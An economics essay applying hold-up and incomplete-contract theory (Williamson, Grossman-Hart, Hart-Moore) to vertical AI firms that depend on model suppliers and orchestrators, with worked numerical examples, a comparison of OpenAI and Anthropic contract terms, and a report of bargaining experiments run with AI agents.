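Only 8% of the developers who named a new model switched suppliers. A supplier could exploit this by retiring a cheap model and offering an expensive successor, but Kim didn't compare prices, so the study can't show whether any supplier gained this way. It also doesn't show that developers were trapped, since they may have preferred the successor.

Verint replaced Claude 3 Haiku with Qwen3-32B as its main model, at lower cost and with equal or better answers, so in this case Anthropic lost business by retiring its model. But Verint had few alternatives. Eleven models passed its checks on privacy, licensing, cost and regional availability, and five of those passed testing. Of the five, only Qwen3-32B covered all the regions Verint needed, and it couldn't process files, so Verint chose Nova 2 Lite for that. Other vertical firms in regulated fields may likewise have far fewer outside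 options than there are models available.

**Routing and defaults.** An orchestrator can change which tool its agent tries first, tighten the rules for being listed, or close a channel. Hydari and Muzaffar give the example of Wolfram, which built a plugin for ChatGPT in 2023 and lost that channel when OpenAI discontinued plugins. An unannounced change in routing would be much harder to document, because the vertical firm sees only the requests that reach it and can't easily tell whether customers have stopped asking or the agent has started calling another tool.

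**Competing products.** Microsoft's Copilot for Legal and OpenAI's Astra for Law compete with vertical firms that depend on those companies. Narayanan and Kapur explain why more such products are likely. If rival models are nearly interchangeable, competition pushes the price of using them towards the cost of running them, and AI companies must look for lasting profits in the products built on top. A platform can also include its own tool in a subscription the customer already pays for, so the tool appears free. A platform that sells its own product also has a reason to use its control over routing or model access against the vertical firms it competes with.

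An orchestrator that studies its usage data for functions worth copying can also see where tasks fail and which answers users correct, and could train its own model on that data. Hydari and Muzaffar report that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google exclude business customers' data from training by default, but add that outsiders can't easily verify whether a platform is only observing usage or also learning from it. According to Narayanan and Kapur, AI companies could train on customers' data at large scale but haven't yet done so, because businesses have been reluctant to allow it.

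### A fixed share of a smaller total

A platform can take more by diverting traffic, even while the agreed revenue share stays fixed. Hydari and Muzaffar also list changes in placement, bundling, refund rules and attribution (the rules that decide which tool gets credit for a sale).

Suppose a legal AI firm keeps 70% of the $10 that customers pay each time an orchestrator's agent uses the firm's tool. With a million uses a year, the firm earns $7 million. If the orchestrator diverts 400,000 of those uses to a tool of its own, the firm still keeps 70%, but of $6 million, so it earns $4.2 million. It would earn the same if the orchestrator diverted no uses and cut the firm's share to 42%.

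Now suppose the orchestrator also credits the firm only when its tool produces the final document, which happens in three quarters of the remaining uses. The firm's income falls to $3.15 million, less than half of what it was, even though the 70% in the contract hasn't changed.

The diversion alone moves $2.8 million from the firm to the orchestrator, before the cost of running the orchestrator's tool. If the orchestrator sent the same 400,000 uses to another partner on the same terms, it would gain nothing directly. It could still threaten to do so in order to win a larger share, and the threat would work best against a firm that had tuned its product to that one agent.

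### Losses that enrich nobody

A vertical firm can also lose an investment without anyone taking it. If a government orders a supplier to withdraw a model, the firm's prompts and fine-tuned weights may become useless, but the supplier loses revenue too. Both also lose if the supplier runs short of chips and cuts every customer's usage limit by a fifth.

In a hold-up, the platform profits because the firm can't leave. Retiring an old model to free chips for a new one isn't hold-up, because the supplier would benefit even if every customer could switch at no cost. OpenAI's closure of fine-tuning may be a similar case, since it destroys customers' work without OpenAI demanding better terms. A supplier that raises its price for everyone during a shortage may only be rationing what it has. It is exploiting customers' dependence if it offers to restore full service at a higher price only to those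 who can't leave.

Both kinds of loss discourage investment, because a firm deciding whether to build cares about how much it will keep, not who gets the rest. They require different protections, however. Common ownership would give a supplier little reason to exploit the vertical firm, but it would not stop a government order from shutting down the model. The firm needs a second supplier to protect itself from that risk.

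### When the platform is exposed

Platforms also make relationship-specific investments. Suppose a model supplier reserves computing capacity for one large legal AI firm, which pays $20 million a year for it. Williamson calls this kind of investment a dedicated asset. If the firm leaves while chips are scarce, the supplier can sell the capacity to another customer at the same price and loses nothing. If chips are plentiful and the supplier could resell the capacity for only $12 million, the firm can press for a discount of up to $8 million. Narayanan and Kapur expect the present chip shortage to be temporary. If they are right, suppliers will become more exposed to such demands as the shortage eases.

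Multi-year contracts, minimum spending and prepaid credits have been described as ways for AI companies to keep customers from leaving. The same terms also protect a supplier that has reserved capacity, so they don't necessarily show that it is exploiting anyone.

Features and staff expertise are harder to resell than chips. AI companies now send engineers to work at large customers and redesign their operations. What those engineers learn about one customer's procedures has limited use at the next, as does a feature that only one customer wanted.

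An orchestrator can also come to depend on a small partner whose tool is essential to others. In Xie's model, a task that needs several agents succeeds only if every one of them does. Three agents that each succeed 90% of the time complete about 73% of such tasks (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9). If one of them handles payments and its developer withdraws it, the other two complete none. Xie concludes that an orchestrator damages its own business when it discourages developers from investing, because other agents become less useful too. This dependence also means that the payment developer could demand better terms if the orchestrator couldn't quickly replace it, while the maker of a contract-review tool with two dozen competitors could not.

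## How much can a bilateral contract protect?

Before investing, a vertical AI firm that fears hold-up can ask the platform to promise not to change the terms later. But most firms never get the chance to ask, and they accept the platform's published terms, in which the platform promises very little.

### The published terms

The main provisions of OpenAI's Services Agreement, in its May 2025 edition, and of Anthropic's Commercial Terms, in force since June 2025, are:

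| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Price | New list prices apply 14 days after posting | New prices apply after 30 days' notice |
| Ending the contract | Either side, after an uncured material breach or if the other becomes insolvent | Either side, for any reason, but Anthropic must give 30 days' notice |
| Training on customers' data | Only if the customer explicitly agrees | None |
| Competition | Customers may not use outputs to develop competing models, with narrow exceptions | Customers may not use the service to build a competing product or train a competing model |
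| Compensation | Usually none for lost profits, and no more than the last 12 months' payments in total | None when Anthropic suspends access over a security or compliance problem |

The terms OpenAI issued in January 2026 keep the clause on compensation, according to ConductAtlas, a service that tracks companies' terms. ConductAtlas found that Anthropic's 2025 terms were still in force in October 2026.

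Anthropic can therefore drop a customer that has done nothing wrong, on a month's notice. OpenAI can't leave so easily, but it can change what it supplies. If an update materially reduces what the service can do, OpenAI must tell the customer, who then has five business days to decide whether to leave. A customer that has committed to a minimum spend owes the rest at once when the agreement ends, unless it left "for cause". The 2025 edition doesn't make clear whether a reduced service counts as cause. Even if the customer would owe nothing, a right to leave is worth little to a firm with a large relationship-specific investment, because that investment loses much of its value when the firm leaves.

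In Kim's study, OpenAI and Anthropic could give anywhere from two months' to a year's notice before retiring a product.

The platforms' rules against competing with them also weaken a vertical firm's outside option. A legal AI firm probably couldn't train its own legal model on GPT-6 Astra's answers, since OpenAI now sells a legal product. Anthropic's restriction is broader because it covers products as well as models. Now that Anthropic has its own legal tools, a literal reading could cover many of the legal AI firms it supplies. Anthropic evidently doesn't read the restriction that way, since it promotes Claude's connections to Harvey and CoCounsel, but a firm without a written exemption depends on Anthropic's restraint. OpenAI's agreement doesn't promise in return that OpenAI will stay out of its customers' markets.

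Developers have even less protection against an orchestrator. OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026) allow the company to refuse or remove any outside application in ChatGPT. It may also remove a GPT, a customised version of ChatGPT built by a user, at any time, for any reason and without notice. Developers also have no say in the user's contract with OpenAI, which determines whether OpenAI may learn from the answers an app sends into a ChatGPT conversation. A law firm's contract may forbid this, while an individual subscriber's may allow it.

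### What negotiation can add

A signed order form gives an OpenAI customer more security. It can set a price that replaces the public list price, and later changes to the general agreement don't affect the order form. But those changes do apply to any service OpenAI launches after the signing, as soon as the customer uses it. So when OpenAI retires the old model, the customer must accept the newer terms along with the newer model.

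The US government has obtained much more protection. In the version of the agreement for federal buyers, approved in April 2026, OpenAI can't materially reduce the service without the government's consent, and no material change takes effect until both sides sign it. If OpenAI discontinues a service, it refunds the unused fees. It must also keep supplying the government during a dispute, which removes the threat of a sudden cut-off. Procurement law required some of these changes, so a legal AI firm can't expect the same treatment, though OpenAI is evidently able to do business on such terms.

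Longer notice is probably the most useful term a vertical firm can request, because it limits how much the platform can extract without requiring either party to predict future events. Suppose a firm needs six months and $60,000 to move its product to another platform, and the product earns $500,000 a month. If the current platform can raise its price on one month's notice, the firm faces five months with no alternative. It would pay up to 5 × $500,000 + $60,000 = $2.56 million more rather than shut the product down. If the platform must give six months' notice, the firm can finish moving before the new price applies, and the most the platform can extract is the $60,000 cost of moving.

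A price guarantee needs service levels to go with it, such as a minimum rate limit and a maximum response time. Otherwise the supplier could keep the price and let the service get slower. A firm can also negotiate help with transition, for example the right to run the old and new models side by side for three months and to export its logs and tests.

Audit rights matter most where the firm can't see what the platform is doing. OpenAI's standard agreement entitles a customer to an independent auditor's security report once a year, but that would not help a firm that suspects an orchestrator of diverting its traffic. An auditor would have to compare the requests the orchestrator received with those it passed on, and check why they differ. Hydari and Muzaffar report that large customers increasingly negotiate limits on the use of their data, and an audit right would make such limits easier to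 enforce.

A negotiated contract can also include terms that favour the platform. A change-of-control clause, like the one in Cursor's case, can let the platform reconsider the relationship when someone buys its customer.

Even a clear promise protects a firm only to the extent that breaking it is penalized. Suppose a firm pays OpenAI $2 million a year and loses $10 million in profit because OpenAI wrongly withheld a model. Under the standard agreement, the firm would ordinarily recover none of the lost profit and at most $2 million for any other loss. These limits don't apply to wilful misconduct, so a deliberate cut-off might cost OpenAI more, but the firm would have to prove in arbitration that the cut-off was deliberate. A negotiated contract can avoid that dispute by setting in advance the sum OpenAI would owe.

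### Why platforms don't promise more

A firm that signed a three-year contract for GPT-4o in 2024 would now be guaranteed access to a model that its competitors have abandoned. A promise of "the best available model" would avoid this, but the parties would then have to agree on which model is best for legal work and on a fair price for it. Bounded rationality prevents them from settling these terms at signing, because the models don't yet exist.

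Costs are just as uncertain. If chips become scarce, a supplier bound to a fixed price may lose money on every token and have good reason to slow the service or look for a way to exit the contract. If costs fall quickly, the vertical firm pays more than its competitors do.

Some of the platform's discretion also protects people outside the contract. In November 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had paused general release of new frontier models until its misuse filters improved. If Anthropic had guaranteed a legal AI firm every new model by a fixed date, it would have had to break the contract or release a model before it thought the safeguards were ready. A law firm waiting for better drafting would bear little of the harm if criminals misused the model, so Anthropic and the legal AI firm can't be relied on to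 bargain for the right amount of caution.

A supplier that can withhold a model for safety reasons could also cite safety to keep it from a competitor. A contract can narrow this discretion without removing it. OpenAI's standard agreement, for example, allows the company to suspend a customer in a security emergency but requires reasonable efforts to keep the suspension narrow and restore access promptly. A firm could also ask for an equal-treatment clause. If the supplier withheld a model from the firm for safety reasons, it would also have to keep the model out of its own competing product. Neither side would need to foresee the particular safety concern. The clause would be harder to apply if the supplier said that its own product had better safeguards.

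### Investments that benefit the investor

A contract can protect an investment without specifying what happens in most future circumstances, provided the investment benefits the party that makes it. Aaron Edlin and Stefan Reichelstein showed this in *Holdups, Standard Breach Remedies, and Optimal Investment* (1996). In their model, the parties sign a simple contract for a fixed quantity at a fixed price. A court enforces the contract, but the parties can renegotiate it.

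Suppose an orchestrator will need either 1 million or 3 million contract reviews from a legal AI firm, with equal probability. The firm can spend $2 million on software that lowers its cost by $1.50 a review. The average saving is 2 million × $1.50 = $3 million, so the software is worth buying. But if the two companies bargain over the price afterwards and split every gain equally, the firm keeps only $1.5 million of the saving, which is less than the software costs, so it doesn't invest.

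Now suppose they sign a contract beforehand for 2 million reviews. The firm keeps the whole saving on those, $3 million. If the orchestrator needs 3 million, they agree on another million and the firm keeps half the saving on those, for a total of $3.75 million. If it needs only 1 million, the orchestrator pays to cancel the rest. Cancelling saves the firm less with the software than without it, which reduces the software's benefit to the firm to $2.25 million. The two benefits average $3 million, so the firm receives the full value of its investment and buys the software.

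The contracted quantity has to be right. For a contract of *q* million reviews, the firm's average benefit is $1.5 million × (*q* + 2)/2, which equals the true saving only when *q* is 2. If *q* is 4, the firm would receive $4.5 million from software that saves $3 million, so it would be willing to spend too much.

Georg Nöldeke and Klaus Schmidt reached a similar result for a single delivery in *Option Contracts and Renegotiation* (1995). Their contract gives the seller an option to deliver at a set price. Suppose a platform values a tool at $12 million, and a firm can spend $3 million to reduce the cost of supplying it from $9 million to $4 million. If they bargain afterwards and split the gain, the firm earns (12 − 4)/2 − 3 = $1 million by investing and (12 − 9)/2 = $1.5 million by not investing. With an option to deliver for $10 million, it earns 10 − 4 − 3 = $3 million by investing and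 10 − 9 = $1 million otherwise. The platform can't bargain the price down, because the firm can deliver and collect the $10 million. This works only if a court can verify that the firm delivered what the contract described.

These results suggest that contracts should protect a vertical firm better against a model supplier than against an orchestrator. When the firm tunes its prompts and agent code to a supplier's model, the investment benefits its own product. A contract for a fixed quantity of tokens at a fixed price could therefore protect much of that investment. The supplier would also have to keep the model available, or offer a successor that works as well with the same prompts and code, long enough for the firm to recover its costs.

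### Investments that benefit the partner

Tuning a connector until Copilot uses it well is different, because it makes Microsoft's product more valuable. Yeon-Koo Che and Donald Hausch called such investments cooperative in *Cooperative Investments and the Value of Contracting* (1999). They proved that if an investment benefits the partner enough, and the parties can't commit not to renegotiate, no contract does better than having none.

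*Does a Renegotiable Option Protect Investment Between LLM Agents?* (Yao, Ye and colleagues, 2026) gives an example that shows why. A supplier can spend $8,000 to adapt a unit for one customer, which raises the unit's value to that customer from $10,000 to $22,000. Nobody else wants the unit. The customer can see whether the supplier adapted it, but a court can't.

If a contract fixes the price at $15,000 and obliges both sides to trade, the supplier gets $15,000 whether or not it adapts the unit, so it won't spend the $8,000 to adapt it. If the customer instead has an option to buy at $15,000, and there can be no sale otherwise, the customer will buy an adapted unit but not an unadapted one. The supplier therefore adapts the unit and earns $15,000 − $8,000 = $7,000.

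That contract works only if the parties keep to it. Once the supplier has spent the $8,000, the customer can let the option lapse and offer $1,000, and the supplier is better off accepting than selling nothing. A supplier that foresees this doesn't adapt. The result holds even if the customer doesn't have all the bargaining power. If the two split the unit's value equally, the supplier earns $11,000 − $8,000 = $3,000 by adapting and $5,000 by not adapting.

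A revenue share makes a vertical firm's investment less purely cooperative, because the firm receives part of what customers pay for better work. But an orchestrator that can divert traffic can take this benefit away, so the share protects the investment only to the extent that routing rules prevent diversion.

### Contracting over what nobody can foresee

Eric Maskin and Jean Tirole challenged the usual explanation for incomplete contracts in *Unforeseen Contingencies and Incomplete Contracts* (1999). A platform and a vertical firm may be unable to describe the connector they will need in three years. But if they can foresee how much each might gain or lose from it, they can agree now on a procedure for revealing those gains or losses once they can describe the connector.

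Such a procedure might work as follows for the supplier and customer above. The customer reports the unit's value and pays $18,000 if it reports $22,000, or $8,000 if it reports $10,000. If the supplier challenges a low report, the customer pays a fine of $20,000 and must decide whether to buy the unit for $16,000. If the unit is actually worth $22,000 to the customer, it will buy, which shows that the report was false, and the supplier receives the fine. If the unit is worth only $10,000 to the customer, it will refuse, the supplier must also pay $20,000, and both fines go to an outsider.

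The customer therefore has no reason to lie, and the supplier has no reason to challenge an honest report. The supplier earns $18,000 − $8,000 = $10,000 by adapting the unit and $8,000 by not doing so, so it adapts, even though no court learns what the unit is worth.

Hart and Moore replied in *Foundations of Incomplete Contracts* (1999) that the parties would have to commit never to renegotiate. The procedure relies on threats that neither side would want to carry out, such as giving $40,000 to an outsider and leaving a useful unit unsold. If both know that they would renegotiate first, the threats are much less effective. Hart and Moore showed that without this commitment, a contract becomes less valuable as the number of things the parties might want to trade increases, and in the limit is no better than no contract. Philippe Aghion and colleagues found in *Subgame-Perfect Implementation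 Under Information Perturbations* (2012) that procedures of this kind can also fail if the parties are even slightly unsure what each other knows about the value.

Hart and Moore's reply is more persuasive for AI contracts because a platform and a vertical firm can sign a new agreement whenever both prefer it, and what they might want to trade changes with every model. But Maskin and Tirole showed that an unpredictable future isn't enough to explain why contracts fail to protect investment. A full explanation must also include the parties' freedom to renegotiate, or some limit on what they can foresee or know about each other's gains.

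### Experiments with people and with AI agents

People invest more than these theories predict. In *Can Contracts Solve the Hold-Up Problem?* (2011), Eva Hoppe and Patrick Schmitz had pairs of participants play the supplier's game once for real money, with the same numbers in euros (adapting cost €8, for example). Yao and colleagues later ran four of the same treatments with AI agents acting for companies. The percentages are the share of all pairs that went ahead with the deal and whose seller invested.

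| Contract | Prediction | People | AI agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | No investment | 41.5% | 0% |
| Fixed price | No investment | 23.4% | 0% |
| Option, with no other sale possible | Investment | 90.9% | 100% |
| Option, but the buyer may offer a new price | No investment | 67.2% | 0% |

In the last row, the option raised investment from 22 of 53 pairs to 43 of 64, even though a buyer who may ignore the option has the same power as a buyer with no contract. Hoppe and Schmitz argued that a general concern for fairness couldn't explain the increase, because such a concern should have produced the same investment in both treatments. They suggested that the contract price changed what each side felt entitled to.

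Hart and Moore proposed this idea in 2008, and Ernst Fehr, Hart and Christian Zehnder tested it in *Contracts as Reference Points* (2011). Buyers in their experiment chose a contract with either a fixed price or a price range, from which they would pick a price after learning the seller's cost. That cost was usually low but sometimes so high that a fixed price ruled out trade. After learning the price, the seller could lower the quality, which hurt the buyer a lot and cost the seller a little.

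When costs were low, sellers with flexible contracts lowered the quality roughly a quarter of the time, which a purely self-interested seller would never do. Sellers with fixed prices lowered it much less often. Buyers chose the fixed price in about half of cases, although it sometimes prevented a profitable trade. This is a reason for a vertical firm to prefer a definite revenue share to a promise to "agree a fair share later", which could leave each side feeling cheated.

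AI agents did not show this sense of entitlement. Yao and colleagues used Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol as sellers and buyers in 96 business scenarios, and told each agent to maximise its company's profit. Sellers adapted the unit in all 288 games with the binding option and in none of the 864 games in which the buyer could set the price. Those 864 games included a treatment that only mentioned $15,000 as a common price. Every buyer refused to sign the fixed-price contract.

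Sellers rarely adapted when buyers could set the price, so the games couldn't show how buyers would have treated an adapted unit. Yao and colleagues therefore asked new buyer agents directly, and none offered more than $1,000 for a unit worth $22,000 to the buyer. In a separate test, all 768 seller agents accepted an offer that was either minimal or half the cost of adapting. Sellers made the same choices about adapting without the instruction to maximise profit, even when the rules were in plain business language.

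Yao and colleagues also changed the numbers so that adapting would lose money, and 184 of 185 sellers declined to adapt. The agents therefore weren't just following a rule that options protect investment.

These results come from AI models playing a one-off game without free conversation, and they don't show how companies would behave. Companies usually deal with each other more than once, and their managers may share the feelings of Hoppe and Schmitz's participants. The results matter more directly if companies let AI agents bargain for them. A clause that people would hesitate to exploit may then offer no protection, so a vertical firm would need terms that hold without that hesitation.

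A contract made things worse in another version of the game, where Yao and colleagues let the seller name the final price. Without a contract, every seller adapted, since it could then charge about $22,000. When the buyer had an option to insist on $15,000, no seller adapted, because adapting would have netted $7,000 and an unadapted unit could be sold for about $10,000. A vertical firm with a strong bargaining position can therefore lose its reason to invest if it agrees to a price cap.

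### Hostages and repeated dealing

When a court can't enforce a promise, a party can make it more believable by putting something of its own at risk. *Credible Commitments* (Williamson, 1983) calls the thing put at risk a hostage. A good hostage is valuable to the side that gives it and worth little to the side that holds it. If a platform deposits $5 million with a vertical firm, for example, the firm may be tempted to invent a breach and keep the money. If the platform instead spends $5 million training its sales staff to sell the firm's product, it loses that investment if it drives the firm away. The firm gains nothing by provoking a dispute, because it can't collect the money spent on training.

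Shares can also act as a hostage, but a small stake is a weak one. If OpenAI's stake in Harvey were 5% (an invented figure), a change in terms that moved $10 million from Harvey to OpenAI would cost OpenAI only about $0.5 million as a shareholder.

The prospect of future business can also lead a platform to keep informal promises. George Baker, Robert Gibbons and Kevin Murphy analysed such promises in *Relational Contracts and the Theory of the Firm* (2002). A party keeps its promise if the future benefits lost by breaking it outweigh the immediate gain.

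Suppose a platform could take $4 million from a vertical firm now by breaking an informal promise, but the firm would then stop cooperating, which would cost the platform $1 million a year from next year onwards. If the platform discounts the future at 20% a year, that loss is worth $1 million/0.2 = $5 million today, so the platform keeps its promise. If there is also a 10% chance each year that the relationship will end anyway, perhaps because the platform launches its own product, the expected loss falls to $3 million and the platform gains more by breaking its promise. Informal agreements are therefore least reliable when a platform is planning to enter the vertical firm's market, which is also when the firm most needs protection.

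A platform with thousands of developers has more to lose if it mistreats one and the others hear about it and stop investing. That risk works best as a deterrent to open acts, such as withdrawing a model or raising a price. It does little to prevent a quiet change in routing.

Baker, Gibbons and Murphy also found that ownership affects whether informal promises are kept, because an asset's owner can profit from breaking a promise in different ways than a party that only uses the asset.

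## Why does ownership change the incentive to invest?

When contracts and informal promises protect an investment too little, Williamson's remedy is to bring both businesses under one owner. Grossman and Hart (1986), in *The Costs and Benefits of Ownership*, asked why that should help, since a supplier who sells the business and stays on to run it as an employee is as self-interested as before.

Grossman and Hart also asked what would then limit the size of firms. Coase had suggested that one owner can manage only so much, but Grossman and Hart replied that the owner could hire another manager. Like Williamson, they considered a merger that seems harmless. In their version, the buyer keeps the supplier's former owner as manager, still pays the old contract price for the goods, and pays the manager all of the supplier's profit.

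Williamson identified a cost of integration, which is that an owner can shift profits through the accounts. But Moore, in *Introductory Remarks on Grossman and Hart, JPE, 1986*, observes that in the earlier literature the costs of integration had little to do with its benefits. Grossman and Hart traced both the costs and the benefits to a single cause.

### Ownership as the right to fill the gaps

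A contract can give a party specific rights, such as the right to 10,000 copies of a book by March, but someone has to make the decisions it leaves open. Grossman and Hart called the rights to make these decisions *residual control rights* and defined an asset's owner as whoever holds them over it.

Their simplest example is a publisher who hires a printer to produce a fixed number of copies. The book sells well, and the publisher wants a second print run that the contract doesn't mention. Whoever owns the press decides whether to print. Suppose, with invented figures, that the extra copies would bring in $50,000 and cost $20,000 to print. If the printer owns the press, the publisher needs the printer's agreement, and an equal split of the $30,000 gain gives each $15,000. If the publisher owns the press, it can order the run, hire someone else to operate the press if the printer refuses,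 and keep the whole gain.

The second run goes ahead in both cases, so ownership changes only who gains from it. But the publisher can foresee this when it decides how much to spend promoting the book. It has more reason to create demand for a second run if it will keep all of the gain.

Under this definition, whether two businesses are integrated depends on who owns the assets, not on job titles. An insurer that owns its agents' equipment and client lists is as integrated as one that employs its agents, even if it calls them independent contractors. The method of payment doesn't determine integration either, since a company can pay an employee by the piece or a contractor a fixed sum. Grossman and Hart also assumed that a merger reveals no new information, because an independent supplier could agree to the same audits as a subsidiary.

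*Incomplete Contracts and Control* (Hart, 2017) uses a power plant and a coal mine to show how ownership can encourage one side to invest and discourage the other. The contract for coal doesn't mention ash. Ten years later, high-ash coal turns out to be cheaper for the mine to produce but more expensive for the plant to burn. An independent mine can demand a high price for switching to cleaner coal. If the plant owns the mine, it can order the switch and replace a manager who refuses. The plant can therefore build next to the mine without fear of hold-up. But a manager with an idea for improving the mine now needs the plant's permission to try it. The plant can demand part of the gain, which gives the manager less reason to look for ideas.

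The merger in Grossman and Hart's puzzle can do harm because the buyer can't bind itself to leave the supplier's manager alone. Its residual control rights cover the decisions that nobody could list in advance.

### What the model assumes

The model has three stages. The parties first agree on who will own which assets, and one may pay the other for them. Each party then chooses how much to invest. Finally, once circumstances become clear, the parties bargain over how to use the assets and divide the gains.

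The first contract can't specify the investments, either because they are too complex to describe or because a court couldn't verify them, although each party can see what the other has done. In Hart's example, a contract could require the power plant to locate next to the mine, but it would be harder to specify the kind of investment the theory is about, such as installing a boiler that burns that mine's coal efficiently.

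The first contract also can't specify how the parties will use the assets later. If it could specify either that use or the investments, the parties could reach *first-best investment*, the amount that maximises their joint gain, no matter who owned the assets. Maskin and Tirole's challenge to incomplete contracts therefore also applies to this theory.

Bargaining in the final stage is efficient because both sides have the same information, negotiating costs nothing, and each side has enough cash to pay the other. They therefore always agree to use the assets in the most valuable way.

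Under these assumptions, once the parties have invested, ownership affects only their outside options, which determine how they divide the gains. They use the assets in the same way whoever owns them. *Property Rights and the Nature of the Firm* (Hart and Moore, 1990) simplifies this further by treating ownership as the right to exclude others from an asset. A party that leaves takes its own skills and the assets it owns, and loses access to everything else. Investments in this version consist of skill and knowledge, which stay with the people who acquired them.

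An extra unit of investment adds more value when the parties work together than when they separate. The difference depends on what the investor owns, because skills are usually worth more to someone who has the assets to use them with.

### The investment rule

Let V be a vertical AI firm and P the platform it works with, each run by an owner who keeps its profits. V invests an amount *i* in learning to fit its product to the platform, and P invests *j* in learning about V's field. These cost *i*²/2 and *j*²/2, in millions of dollars, so each extra unit costs more than the last. The investments create a joint value of 8*i* + 4*j*.

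If talks fail, V gets *vi* and P gets *pj*, where *v* and *p* are their outside returns per unit of investment and depend on who owns the assets. With equal bargaining power, each side gets its outside option plus half of what they gain by agreeing. After its own costs, V is left with

*vi* + (8*i* + 4*j* − *vi* − *pj*)/2 − *i*²/2.

An extra unit of *i* adds $8 million to the joint value, and V keeps half of that. The extra unit also raises V's outside option by *v*. V receives this *v* in full, but the gain left to divide shrinks by the same amount, which costs V half of it. The extra unit therefore brings V a total of (8 + *v*)/2. V keeps investing until the next unit would cost more than that, and P reasons in the same way, so

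*i* = (8 + *v*)/2 and *j* = (4 + *p*)/2.

At the first best, V would count the full $8 million and ignore *v*, because the two companies never separate. In practice, V gives equal weight to the joint return and the outside return, so it invests partly to create value and partly to strengthen its bargaining position, even though it never uses its outside option. V invests too little as long as *v* is less than 8.

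Ownership affects investment only if it changes the return on an extra unit of investment. Suppose that owning an asset would bring V a fixed $20 million if V left, however much it had invested. V would get $10 million more in the bargaining but would invest the same amount. An asset can therefore give its owner a lot of bargaining power without changing how much the owner invests. The rule also depends on how the parties bargain, as later modifications of the model showed.

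### A worked case

Suppose that if each company owns its own assets, both outside returns are 2. If V owns everything, its outside return is 6 and P's is 0. If P owns everything, V's is 0 and P's is 3. The rule then gives these results, with money in millions of dollars:

| Who owns the assets | *i* | *j* | Joint value | Total cost | Net joint gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each owns its own | 5 | 3 | 52 | 17 | 35 |
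| V owns all | 7 | 2 | 64 | 26.5 | 37.5 |
| P owns all | 4 | 3.5 | 46 | 14.125 | 31.875 |
| First best | 8 | 4 | 80 | 40 | 40 |

With separate ownership, each company could still make some use of what it had learned if they split. V therefore invests (8 + 2)/2 = 5 and P invests (4 + 2)/2 = 3. Both invest less than they should, and V's shortfall is larger.

If V owns everything and talks fail, V loses P's knowledge but keeps P's assets. Most of V's learning would still be useful, so V invests 7. P's former owner, who now works for V, would leave without any assets to apply their learning to, so *j* falls to 2. V's larger investment adds $4 million to the net joint gain, and P's smaller one subtracts $1.5 million. V's ownership is therefore $2.5 million better than separate ownership.

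When P owns everything, V's team would have nothing to use its skills on if it left, so V invests only half the first-best amount. P's investment rises from 3 to 3.5, which adds less than $0.4 million, while the fall in V's investment costs $3.5 million. Ownership by P is the worst of the three arrangements because it discourages the more valuable investment.

At the first best, each side would invest as if it kept the whole joint return. No allocation of the assets achieves this here, because any asset that strengthens V's outside option is unavailable to P if the two part ways.

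The parties have reason to choose the best of the three arrangements themselves. Under separate ownership, V ends up with $15.5 million after its costs and P with $19.5 million. If V owned everything, V would have $28.5 million and P $9 million, before any payment for the assets. V would therefore pay up to $13 million for P's assets, and P would accept anything over $10.5 million. P would gain only about $2.6 million by owning V's assets, while V would lose $5.75 million, so P couldn't make an offer that V would accept. But if V can't raise $10.5 million, the companies will stay separate even though they would jointly do better under V's ownership.

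V wouldn't always be the best owner. If each unit of *j* added $10 million to the joint value instead of $4 million, and nothing else changed, separate ownership would be best. It would produce a net joint gain of $69.5 million, compared with $69 million if V owned the assets and about $67.9 million if P did. If each unit of *j* added $20 million, P should own everything. Grossman and Hart reached the same general conclusion, that one side should own all the assets when its investment matters much more than the other's, and that ownership should stay separate when both investments matter.

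In their original model, an owner can also invest too much. Without an agreement, an owner who controls all the assets would use them only for its own benefit, and its investment might return more under that use than under the one the parties would agree on. If V's outside return were 10, for example, it would invest 9, one unit more than the first best. Hart and Moore's assumptions rule out such overinvestment.

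### Who should own the client list?

Grossman and Hart applied their theory to insurance, where the asset is an agent's client list. There is only one list, so either the insurer or the agent must own it.

An agent can make clients more likely to renew by choosing suitable policies for them and handling their claims quickly. The insurer can't verify this effort directly, so it rewards the agent with a commission at each renewal. If the insurer owns the client list, it may later raise its prices or let its service decline. Clients then leave, and the agent loses the commissions that were supposed to pay for the earlier effort. An agent who owns the list can move those clients to another insurer, but this gives the original insurer less reason to spend money attracting clients.

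The theory therefore predicts that agents will own the list where renewal depends heavily on their work. Life insurance customers seldom switch companies, and an agent's handling of claims has little effect on whether they renew. In the US figures that Grossman and Hart cited, agents who owned their lists sold about 65% of property and casualty insurance, measured by premiums, but only about 12% of life insurance.

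The economist Howard Marvel had offered a different explanation, that insurers use exclusive agents so that clients attracted by the insurer's advertising don't end up with a competitor. Grossman and Hart objected that this didn't explain why exclusive agents were so much more common in life insurance. That pattern fits their own theory, but it is weak evidence because the two broad kinds of insurance being compared differ in many other ways.

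### Which assets belong together?

Hart and Moore extended the theory to any number of people and assets. They divided the gains using the Shapley value, which gives each person the average of what they would add to the group across every order in which its members could join. With two people, this is the equal split used above. In larger groups, an investor's share generally falls as the investor needs agreement from more people.

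Their example is a luxury yacht. A chef can spend 100 to learn a particular cuisine and create a service worth 240 to a tycoon, the only customer who can afford it. The yacht also needs a skipper, but the chef and the tycoon could easily hire a different one.

If the skipper owns the yacht, the chef needs both the skipper and the tycoon to agree. A three-way split gives the chef 80, which is less than the cost of learning, so the chef doesn't learn. If the tycoon owns the yacht, the chef bargains only with the tycoon, receives 120, and learns. The chef would also learn if the chef owned the yacht, because the chef would again bargain only with the tycoon.

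**Control should go to whoever is indispensable.** Now suppose the skipper can also spend 100 on studying the history of the local islands and planning better routes, which adds another 240. If the chef owns the yacht, the skipper would have to share this 240 with both the chef and the tycoon, so the skipper doesn't invest. If the tycoon owns it, both the chef and the skipper invest, and the net gain rises from 140 to 280. The tycoon should therefore own the yacht despite investing nothing. Everyone needs the tycoon's agreement anyway, so giving anyone else control only adds another person to bargain with.

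Indispensable people also limit what a buyer gains from an acquisition. Hart points out that if nobody else could run the coal mine, its manager could demand a huge raise for switching to cleaner coal, even as an employee of the power plant. In the extreme case where every person is indispensable to every asset, ownership makes no difference to investment. V and P would both have outside returns of 0 under any ownership arrangement, so V would invest 4 and P would invest 2.

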